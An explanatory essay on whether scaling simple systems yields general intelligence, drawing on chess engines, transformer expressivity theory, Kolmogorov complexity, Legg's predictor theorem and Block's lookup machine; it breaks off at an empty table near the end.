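# Does scaling up a simple system make it generally intelligent? The evidence from chess programs and language models

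## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that giving a simple system more information, computing power or both, without redesigning it, is enough to make it intelligent. The argument is mostly about two kinds of program, chess engines and language models. A chess engine is a program that only chooses chess moves, and programmers have been running engines on ever faster computers for half a century. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to follow instructions and reason. Chess engines passed the best humans long ago but still only play chess, whereas language models improved at many tasks at once. A large part of the puzzle is why scaling had such different results in the two cases.

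*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) rejects the hypothesis but states its strong form fairly: the structure of general intelligence is already in the statistical regularities of large and varied datasets, and a big enough model will extract it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, suggests that if more computation means more intelligence, as it seems to in chess engines, then adding computation alone might carry AI well past human level, but it leaves open whether that condition holds.

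### Turing's question about size

The British mathematician Alan Turing raised a version of the question before either kind of program was in use. In response to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, Turing (1950) compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, the old name for a nuclear reactor. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one each neutron sets off more until the pile destroys itself. Turing thought most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a fairly small proportion were super-critical and built a whole theory out of one suggestion. Animal minds seemed to him clearly sub-critical. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical.

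Turing admitted that this was not a convincing argument, and the comparison doesn't identify what in a mind corresponds to the size of the pile. Turing also saw programming, rather than size, as the main obstacle. Turing put the brain's storage at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, but would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9, about half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to pass for human in written conversation. Existing machines were probably fast enough, but Turing estimated that programming one would occupy sixty people for fifty years. Turing therefore suggested writing a much simpler program, a child's mind with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. This proposal is closer than the atomic pile to how people build language models today. Turing didn't know whether to start the education with chess or with English,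 and recommended trying both.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together three claims that can come apart:

- Improvement: more resources make the system better at what it already does.
- New behaviour: at some scale the system starts doing kinds of thing that smaller versions could not do.
- Spread: the gains reach tasks that nobody built the system for.

An engine that plays better on every faster computer is good evidence of improvement and no evidence at all of spread.

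The claim of new behaviour, which Turing's pile illustrates, is the hardest of the three to assess. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is near chance level in small models and appears in larger ones, but Genewein and colleagues warn that at least some of these jumps may come from how testers score the results. Whether a behaviour counts as new can also depend on the observer. If an engine on a faster machine finds a queen sacrifice that gains an advantage twelve moves later, a spectator sees a new kind of play, while the programmer sees the same loop running for longer.

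Testing whether ability spreads to new tasks requires knowing which tasks the system has already practised. This is easy to establish for a chess engine. It is harder for a language model whose training text covers much of the internet, because a task that looks new to the tester may already appear in that text. Apparent transfer (improvement on one task that comes from training on another) may then be the result of practice on the same task.

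### What grows, and what stays simple

"More resources" can mean at least five different things.

| Resource | In a chess engine | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | Files of opening moves and solved endgames | Documents that the model can look up |
| Parameters | Adjustable numbers in the formula or network that scores positions | Adjustable numbers throughout the network |
| Training data | Recorded games, or games the engine plays against itself | Text, code and practice problems |
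| Training computation | Arithmetic spent once, to tune the scoring | Arithmetic spent once, while the model learns |
| Run-time computation | Search: examining moves and replies before choosing | Writing out intermediate steps before answering |

These partly substitute for one another. An engine can work out an endgame each time it comes up, or its programmer can solve the endgame once and store the result.

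"Simple" here means that the rules or the learning method have a short description. The exact mathematical version of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. The rules of chess and a basic search procedure likewise fit on a few pages, however many positions the computer examines. A language model is simple only before training, because its learning method is short but the finished model, with all its parameters, is one of the most complicated objects people have made.

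The condition "without redesigning it" is harder to meet than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every domain that isn't a toy, including chess, and that the big gains came from searching more cleverly. Their estimate of recent growth in AI also includes both scale and redesign. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", though they stress that the individual factors are uncertain. The factor of 3 comes from redesign and accounts for a little under half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so crediting all recent progress to scale overlooks a lot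 of engineering. Kriuk goes further and argues, though without measuring it, that the human effort of choosing data, objectives and settings has grown along with the models. If so, the right kind of test would hold the design fixed and change only the resource.

### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line. Without that function, many layers of units could compute no more than a single layer. Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in some examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It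 repeats this with new batches of examples an enormous number of times.

For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the error is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. The training data can be so large because the text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

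Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer. In a step called attention, the network compares each position in the text with the earlier ones, weights those by relevance, and mixes in their contents in proportion. This lets the list for "it" pick up information from the noun it refers to. A small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the network uses the list at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

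One pass through the layers takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. A model therefore gets more run-time computation mainly by writing more tokens, including intermediate steps that it can then use as input.

Next-token prediction is now only one stage of training. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and after that on practice tasks with rewards. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages have started to use as much computation as the prediction stage, or more. A 2026 model is therefore a less clean example of "one simple rule, scaled up" than a 2020 model was. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

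### Two meanings of "general"

Narrow capability is skill confined to the task or domain that a system's makers prepared it for. General capability is skill across many tasks, including tasks outside that preparation. Researchers have defined generality more precisely in two ways, one based on breadth and the other on how efficiently a system learns.

The breadth version comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who boil down a collection of expert definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

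Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

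Legg and Hutter apply this to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in one environment and next to nothing elsewhere, so its score is very low. They remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They rank it below an almost trivial learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, then takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The learner's score rises again if the table covers the last two steps instead of one, because the longer table can capture every pattern the shorter one could, and others.

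That is a small proof of concept for the scaling hypothesis, because the same rule produces more general intelligence when it has more memory. But the table grows quickly as the learner looks back further. If each step can turn out in 100 ways, a table that looks back two steps needs 10,000 rows, and one that looks back five steps needs ten billion, most of which the learner will never fill. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that brute-force approximations to the ideal agent similarly need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains in intelligence.

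Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since K is not computable. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify giving simple environments more weight. Deep Blue scores badly under any weighting that doesn't favour chess, because it fails in almost every other environment.

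*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, given how different the new tasks are from the old ones. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing in the knowledge by hand or by adding training data until it covers nearly every situation the system will meet. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game without getting any better at handling unfamiliar situations.

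Chess is a warning against inferring general intelligence from skill at one task. Psychologists in the 1970s expected that a champion program would need planning, learning and the rest of human reasoning, because human champions do. But people have to use a general ability to learn chess, while an engine can be built to play well without one. Chollet writes that general abilities lead to chess skill, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

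Chollet also judged that the neural networks of 2019 were similar to lookup tables, able to handle new examples of a familiar task and little else. The paper allowed that later methods might generalise better, and its definition doesn't depend on this empirical claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the puzzle test Chollet built on the definition, now called ARC-AGI, may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

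The choice between these definitions matters for the scaling hypothesis because adding data can raise a model's score on one and lower it on the other. Suppose developers give a model ten times the training data and it then passes twice as many tests. Its breadth has doubled, but its skill per example, roughly counted, has fallen to a fifth. Kriuk makes a similar distinction, granting that scale has been "triumphant" at covering tasks but calling the result "broader narrow intelligence", since people still have to adapt the model to new work through prompts, retrieval and further training. A defender of scale can reply that the earlier training is the model's education, and that the fair test is how quickly the educated model learns the next task. Chollet's definition would still count that training as part of the experience the model needed to gain its skills. Genewein and colleagues partly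 agree, noting that Legg and Hutter's scale should be applied to the architecture together with its training method, because a finished model has already seen its data.

### Measuring strength at chess

Within chess, at least, measurement is in good shape. The Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which the expected score between two players follows, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's,

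expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to about 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 91%. The expected score differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win, so 76% over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

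The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players whose games produced it. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, most players above 2500 are grandmasters, and Magnus Carlsen holds the record at 2882. The free server Lichess uses another system, Glicko-2, which starts newcomers at 1500, and Lichess' *Chess rating systems* states that ratings from different sites can't be compared directly. Engine lists rate programs on their games against other programs, using time limits and hardware that the list's maintainers choose. Researchers who run a tournament among language models may compute ratings from those games alone, starting from an arbitrary number. A model rated 1500 in such a tournament might lose to a beginner or beat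 a good club player, and the only way to find out is to have it play opponents from the human pool.

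## What theory says more computation lets a simple system express

Mathematicians can work out a system's expressive power, which is the range of functions it could compute and problems it could solve with the best possible settings for its parameters. Expressive power gives the scaling hypothesis its strongest theoretical support, because some extremely simple rules can carry out any computation given enough memory and time.

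### Simple rules that can compute anything

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together, repeatedly, by one fixed rule. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The cell becomes 0 when the three values read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Matthew Cook proved, in work published in 2004, that this rule is universal, meaning that for every computer program, Rule 110 can carry out the program's calculation from some starting row. His construction uses small patterns that travel along the row, carry information and alter one another when they collide.

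Turing described the first universal device in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of instructions. The universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine. Yurii Rogozhin's version from the 1990s has only 22 instructions, yet with enough tape and time it can solve any problem that a later computer can. Even moving fluids may be universal, since *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of AI-written results, includes a paper on universal computation in fluid flows.

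Rule 110 can run any program, so if any program is intelligent, a mechanism this simple can be intelligent too. But the program has to be encoded in the starting row, and Cook's proof doesn't show how to find a program that is intelligent. On a random row, extra cells and steps just produce more pattern. For the hypothesis to hold, the program has to come from somewhere, and in a language model it comes from training.

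Neural networks have a universality theorem of their own. In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with one layer of nonlinear units between input and output can match any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, to any desired accuracy, if it has enough units. For example, in a network with a single input, a unit with a steep S-shaped response approximates a step, with an output near 0 below some threshold and near 1 above it. Subtracting one step from another that starts slightly earlier leaves a narrow bar. A row of these bars, each scaled to the height of the target curve at that point, approximates the curve, and using more, narrower bars improves the approximation.

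The number of bars required can be enormous. If each input needs ten bars, two inputs together need 100, and ten inputs need 10 billion, although many functions can be approximated with fewer. The theorem also gives no guarantee outside the range where the bars were fitted, and it allows a new, larger network for each new target or level of accuracy. A language model has to handle short and long texts with the same parameters, and the theoretical results for that case are weaker.

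### The limit on answering in one pass

The relevant theory treats a computation as a circuit, in which simple gates combine input bits to produce an answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth is also the number of rounds the circuit needs if all the gates in a round work at once.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. The number of gates may grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Each gate can take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. A longer input can therefore have more gates working on it, but not more rounds. These circuits can still add, multiply and sort long lists of numbers.

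A transformer that answers in one pass stays inside this class, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) summarise the reason in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Circuits with majority gates can compute both the weighted averages in a layer's attention step and the small network that follows in a fixed number of rounds. Stacking these circuits, one per layer, keeps the total fixed because the number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text.

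The result assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. With a constant number of bits, the transformer is even weaker and belongs to a class of circuits without majority gates. Unlimited precision would make it stronger, but no real computer has that.

Making the model wider doesn't let it compute anything outside TC0 either. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers whose width grows polynomially with the input can compute everything in TC0 but nothing beyond it. So extra parameters can have quite different effects depending on whether developers use them to widen layers or to add more layers.

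### Following pieces around a chessboard

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give a chess task that probably lies outside TC0. The system only has to read a list of moves and report where the pieces end up, not choose good moves.

In one construction, a black rook starts on a8 and black queens start on b8, c8, d8 and e8. A list records each move only by its starting square and target square. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. All of Black's moves run in straight lines, so a rook or a queen can make them, and the list is the same whichever piece is on which square. A similar sequence swaps any other pair. The problem is to work out from the list whether the rook is back on a8 after hundreds of swaps.

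Following the moves in order is easy. Suppose the swaps are a8 with c8, then c8 with e8, then b8 with e8. The rook goes from a8 to c8, then to e8, and ends on b8. If the swaps happen in reverse order, the first two don't move the rook and the last takes it to c8, so the order matters. The order doesn't matter for flips of a light switch, so counting them and checking whether the total is even gives the answer in a few rounds, however many flips there were.

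Mathematicians know shallow shortcuts for rearrangements of up to four objects, but none for five. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC1, which allows the number of rounds to grow with the logarithm of the input length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in this class can be converted into tracking five objects. The growth is logarithmic because a circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds and about a million take twenty.

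Merrill and colleagues limit their claim to lists of squares because, they note, ordinary chess notation may make the pieces easier to track. Ordinary notation names the piece, so a reader could find the rook by looking for the last rook move.

### An unproved assumption

The argument works only if TC0 differs from NC1. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody has proved that NC1 contains anything more. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that no problem solvable in polynomial time has been proved to lie outside TC0. If the two classes are the same, a shallow circuit for the rook problem exists, and a wide enough transformer could express it.

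Whether TC0 equals NC1 apparently remains open, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open the broader question of whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, which covers results up to 7 October, has 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns TC0 and NC1.

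In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algebraic circuits in that result may be much weaker than ordinary circuits, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

Experts disagree about how soon researchers will find such techniques. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far". A week later, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he did not expect to live to see one. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

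Most specialists believe that the classes differ, but beliefs of this kind can be wrong. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of constraints on three variables each. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a method that beats every such bound, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The limit on one-pass transformers is therefore well supported but not proved, because it is conditional on the classes being different.

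### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more rounds of computation, and theorists ask how the number of steps must grow with the input length n.

| Written steps | Number when n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most the problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Still at most TC0 |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Tracking tasks with a fixed number of states, including the five pieces |
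| Polynomial | A million, for n² steps | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed only that a model taking a logarithmic number of steps stays within a somewhat larger class, the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. Later work tightened this to TC0, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof. A model that can write s different symbols can produce at most s^(c log₂ n) different transcripts in c log₂ n steps. That equals n^(c log₂ s), which is polynomial in n, so a circuit can include a separate checker for every possible transcript. Each checker checks at once, for every step, whether the model would have written that symbol after the earlier ones. The circuit then takes its answer from the transcript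 that passes, and the whole procedure adds only two rounds.

A real vocabulary, however, might have 100,000 tokens, so ten steps would allow 10^50 transcripts. This still counts as polynomial growth, but no one could build a circuit that large. The theorem rules out a gain only in the limit of very long inputs, so a real model may still benefit from writing ten tokens.

With a linear number of steps, the model can solve the rook problem as a person with a pencil would, by writing down the new arrangement after each swap. Each pass then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal's results also imply that, with a linear number of steps, a transformer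 can solve only problems that take at most roughly n² time on an ordinary computer.

With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It can't solve problems outside P because each token takes a polynomial amount of arithmetic, so polynomially many tokens do too. To show that it can solve every problem in P, the proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine. The transformer has no tape, so it records in its own text which symbol the machine wrote at each step and which way it moved. To find the symbol on the current square, it adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off what it wrote.

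A transformer with no limit on its number of steps can imitate any Turing machine, so it is universal, like Rule 110. Many earlier proofs used a simplified form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues for the form that real models use.

Something close to a theorem supports the hypothesis here. If TC0 and NC1 differ, more run-time computation lets a system with fixed parameters and an unchanged design solve new kinds of problem, provided the computation keeps growing with the size of the problem. Real models have a maximum text length, which limits this growth. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

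### Looped and deeper transformers

A looped transformer gets more rounds without writing, by sending its lists of numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that loops can reproduce any deterministic chain of written steps in the same number of iterations. It also cites Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 result that a logarithmic number of loops can do more than a logarithmic number of written steps. A written step adds one token, whereas a loop revises the list at every position in the text. Loops can therefore combine swaps in pairs, as in the circuit described earlier. Following the rook through a thousand swaps takes about ten rounds of pairing, each of which takes a fixed number of loops.

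Ordinary layers can do the same, so the TC0 limit matters less in practice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 96 layers. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes only twenty rounds, so a model that deep might have enough layers for the calculation, even though no fixed depth is enough for sequences of every length. But training may not produce such an efficient method.

Merrill and colleagues measured the fewest layers a trained model needed to exceed 90% accuracy on tracking tasks. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running summary, needed only one at every length tested. Walker and Lyons (2026) found a similar gap in *Chess-World-Model*, using data from ten million real chess games. Their models had to work out the exact board from a list of moves, and the recurrent ones did much better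 than a transformer of the same size, at both about 3 million and about 8 million parameters.

Transformers nevertheless replaced recurrent networks in large language models because they are easier to scale up. A transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, so developers can spread the work over many chips, while an ordinary recurrent network has to go through the text in order. But this parallel design also limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Some newer recurrent designs are meant to train in parallel without this limit. Merrill and colleagues built one that learned the five-object task with one layer, but they left open whether it would work in a large language model.

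### Chess on larger boards

More rounds don't remove every limit. Chess can be generalized to an n by n board, with more pieces as the board grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in this game is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, where the exponent may be a polynomial in the input length. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

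Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution, so generalised chess has none either. Unlike the limit for the rook problem, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, and the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which was about 3-SAT, doesn't affect it. So a transformer with a polynomial number of written steps can't play perfectly on every size of board, whatever its training, and neither can any chess engine or person working within polynomial time. The proof requires games that can last for exponentially many moves, so it wouldn't apply under a version of the fifty-move rule that kept all games to polynomial length.

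The EXPTIME-completeness theorem doesn't apply to normal chess, because the board has a fixed size. There are about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, so a finite table could in principle hold the right result for each, and looking one up would take a fixed amount of time. Nobody can build such a table, but only because it would be too large. An engine also doesn't need to play perfectly to beat a grandmaster. It only has to make fewer serious mistakes, and this kind of complexity theory doesn't cover how much computation it takes to play very well.

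### What a system can express and what it learns

These results all concern what a system could do with some setting of its parameters. Training still has to find that setting, and it mostly fails on some simple tasks. One such task is to tell whether the bits in the same 50 hidden positions of each random 100-bit string include an even number of 1s. A small network can do this with the right parameters. But training adjusts parameters a little at a time to reduce the average error. A guess based on only 49 of the 50 bits is no more accurate than a coin toss, so training gets almost no signal until it has identified all 50.

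Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that methods relying only on averages over the data can't learn these tasks efficiently, and ordinary network training is close to being such a method. Yet a little over 100 examples contain enough information to recover the hidden selection with simple algebra. Training becomes much easier if each example also shows the running answer after every bit, because changes in that answer reveal which bits count.

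The tracking experiments may show the same gap. Merrill and colleagues included a task that TC0 circuits can express, and transformers still needed more layers for longer sequences. They suggest that transformers may be unable to express the task, or may be able to express it but have trouble learning it. The experiment doesn't show which is true. Some theorists now study learning directly. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that training that rewards only the final answer leads transformers to reason, but only with the right data.

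No general theory yet connects the formal results to the behaviour of trained models. Kolaitis and Sengupta call making this connection a central challenge, and Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that we have "no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

Even a complete account of what a system can express would not explain intelligence. Rogozhin's 22-instruction machine can run the best chess engine in the world, but it can also run a program that resigns on the first move. The two programs get different scores on Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages reward over many environments, even though the same machine runs both.

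## What theory says about the information a capable system needs

The program that plays the best chess and the program that resigns on the first move contain different information. A standard measure of the information in a string, such as a program's code, is its Kolmogorov complexity, or K, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The first million binary digits of π look random but have a tiny K, because a short program can compute them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in 500,000 of those strings can be printed by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Changing the programming language changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, whatever the string.

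No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, stop at the first with a K above a billion bits, and print it. That short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's K being above a billion bits.

### An ideal predictor that no computer can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal predictor. It takes every program whose output starts with the data seen so far, gives each a weight of 2^(−length), and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. Suppose the data are 010101. A 10-bit program that alternates 0 and 1 forever fits the data, and so does a 15-bit program that prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program gets 32 times the weight, so the vote strongly favours 0.

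This works very well in theory. A predictor that always picks the symbol with more weight makes at most about 1.4 × K mistakes over an entire infinite sequence generated by a K-bit program. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most about 1,400 mistakes. But some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all, so the predictor can never finish adding up the weights.

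### Legg's theorem

Practical predictors, such as the Lempel-Ziv method behind many file compressors, learn some patterns and miss others. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that no computable predictor can be both short and nearly as general as Solomonoff's, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Legg counted a sequence as learned if every guess was right from some point on. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant that doesn't depend on n.

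The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts by guessing 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, which makes a tie, and the cycle repeats. The result is 101010..., a simple alternating pattern in which this predictor gets every bit wrong.

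The program for such a sequence is the predictor plus a few lines that output the opposite of each guess, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n, so the predictor itself must have a complexity of about n or more.

About n bits are also enough for a predictor to learn any sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. Legg's construction runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the data. It needs one built-in number, the count of those programs that print forever, so that it can stop waiting for the others. Legg also proved that, beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a particular predictor has this ability. Legg concluded that from some point on, work on very general predictors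 has to be mainly experimental, as AI development is now.

The theorem rules out a short program that can learn *every* sequence up to a complexity far above its own, but a short program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a few lines of code that look for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats a random billion-bit string forever.

The sequences that cause this problem are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. By the 300th symbol that allows about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it is hard to see how a physical process could compute anything slower. But this predictor tries every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so nobody could run it past the first few dozen symbols.

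So with unlimited computation, a short program would be enough for almost any prediction problem that could arise in the world. The theorem is more restrictive when computation is limited, because its proof also works for measures of complexity that count running time, since flipping a bit takes almost no time. By such a measure, a very general predictor has to be long, slow or both.

### How a short learning method becomes a complicated model

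A language model is a long program, and its length lets it avoid being slow. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with the training program, the training text and the seed for the random starting parameters could in principle reproduce them, so their Kolmogorov complexity, K, can't be much more than that of the three combined. The program and the seed are small, so nearly all of the finished model's K must come from the text.

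A short learning method gets around Legg's theorem because the predictor it produces can be as complex as the data it took in. Complexity is necessary but not sufficient, because a model could fill its parameters with useless detail.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. The rules and the learning method are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure its megabytes of parameters contain almost no information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this odd result to the measure, which ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. The rules of chess and a trained network may be equivalent for someone with unlimited computing time, which nobody has.

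Their alternative considers only programs that run within a time limit. It uses the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. The bits used to encode the data measure what still looks random to that learner. A good random-number generator produces almost no epiplexity, while some cellular automata produce a lot of it from a very short rule.

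Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. In one, each game's moves came before the final board, so the model could determine the board just by following the moves. In the other, the final board came first, and the model had to work out how the players might have reached it. The second format was harder to predict, but with enough computation, models extracted more structure from it. After further training on new tasks, these models matched the others at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. The models therefore learned more from the same games when the prediction task was harder, even though the harder format added no new facts.

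### A machine made only of stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that stores every answer and works nothing out. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that opens with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on.

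The machine would pass an hour-long version of Turing's test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers supplied all the wit in its replies. Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant moves aren't evidence of his own skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so even perfect behaviour in every possible test wouldn't show that the system is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself reveals its lack of intelligence.

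Like the lookup table in Chollet's example, the machine would improve with every new entry but could never answer a remark that nobody had written down.

### Chess tables that play perfectly

Chess players have a real version of Block's machine. An endgame table lists every position with a given set of pieces, along with its result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards from checkmate. It first marks all the checkmates, then the positions where a player can deliver one, then those where every move allows the opponent to do so. It continues until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining ones are draws.

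revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reported that the tables for seven pieces, counting both kings, took five months on two machines. With them, a computer can play positions that no human could. In one, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. Lichess' *Op1* (2026) describes the first large set of eight-piece tables, which covers only positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way to promotion. The set contains 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games. It confirms that Black had exactly one drawing move at a critical point in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, which had taken analysts about thirty years to establish. Lichess sees no prospect of a complete eight-piece set for now.

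Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimates that there are about 5 × 10^44 legal chess positions. Tromp drew two million positions at random from a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 that includes every legal one, and collaborators checked which of them a real game could reach. About 5.5% were reachable, and the statistical error in the estimated total is less than 1%.

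| Positions | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
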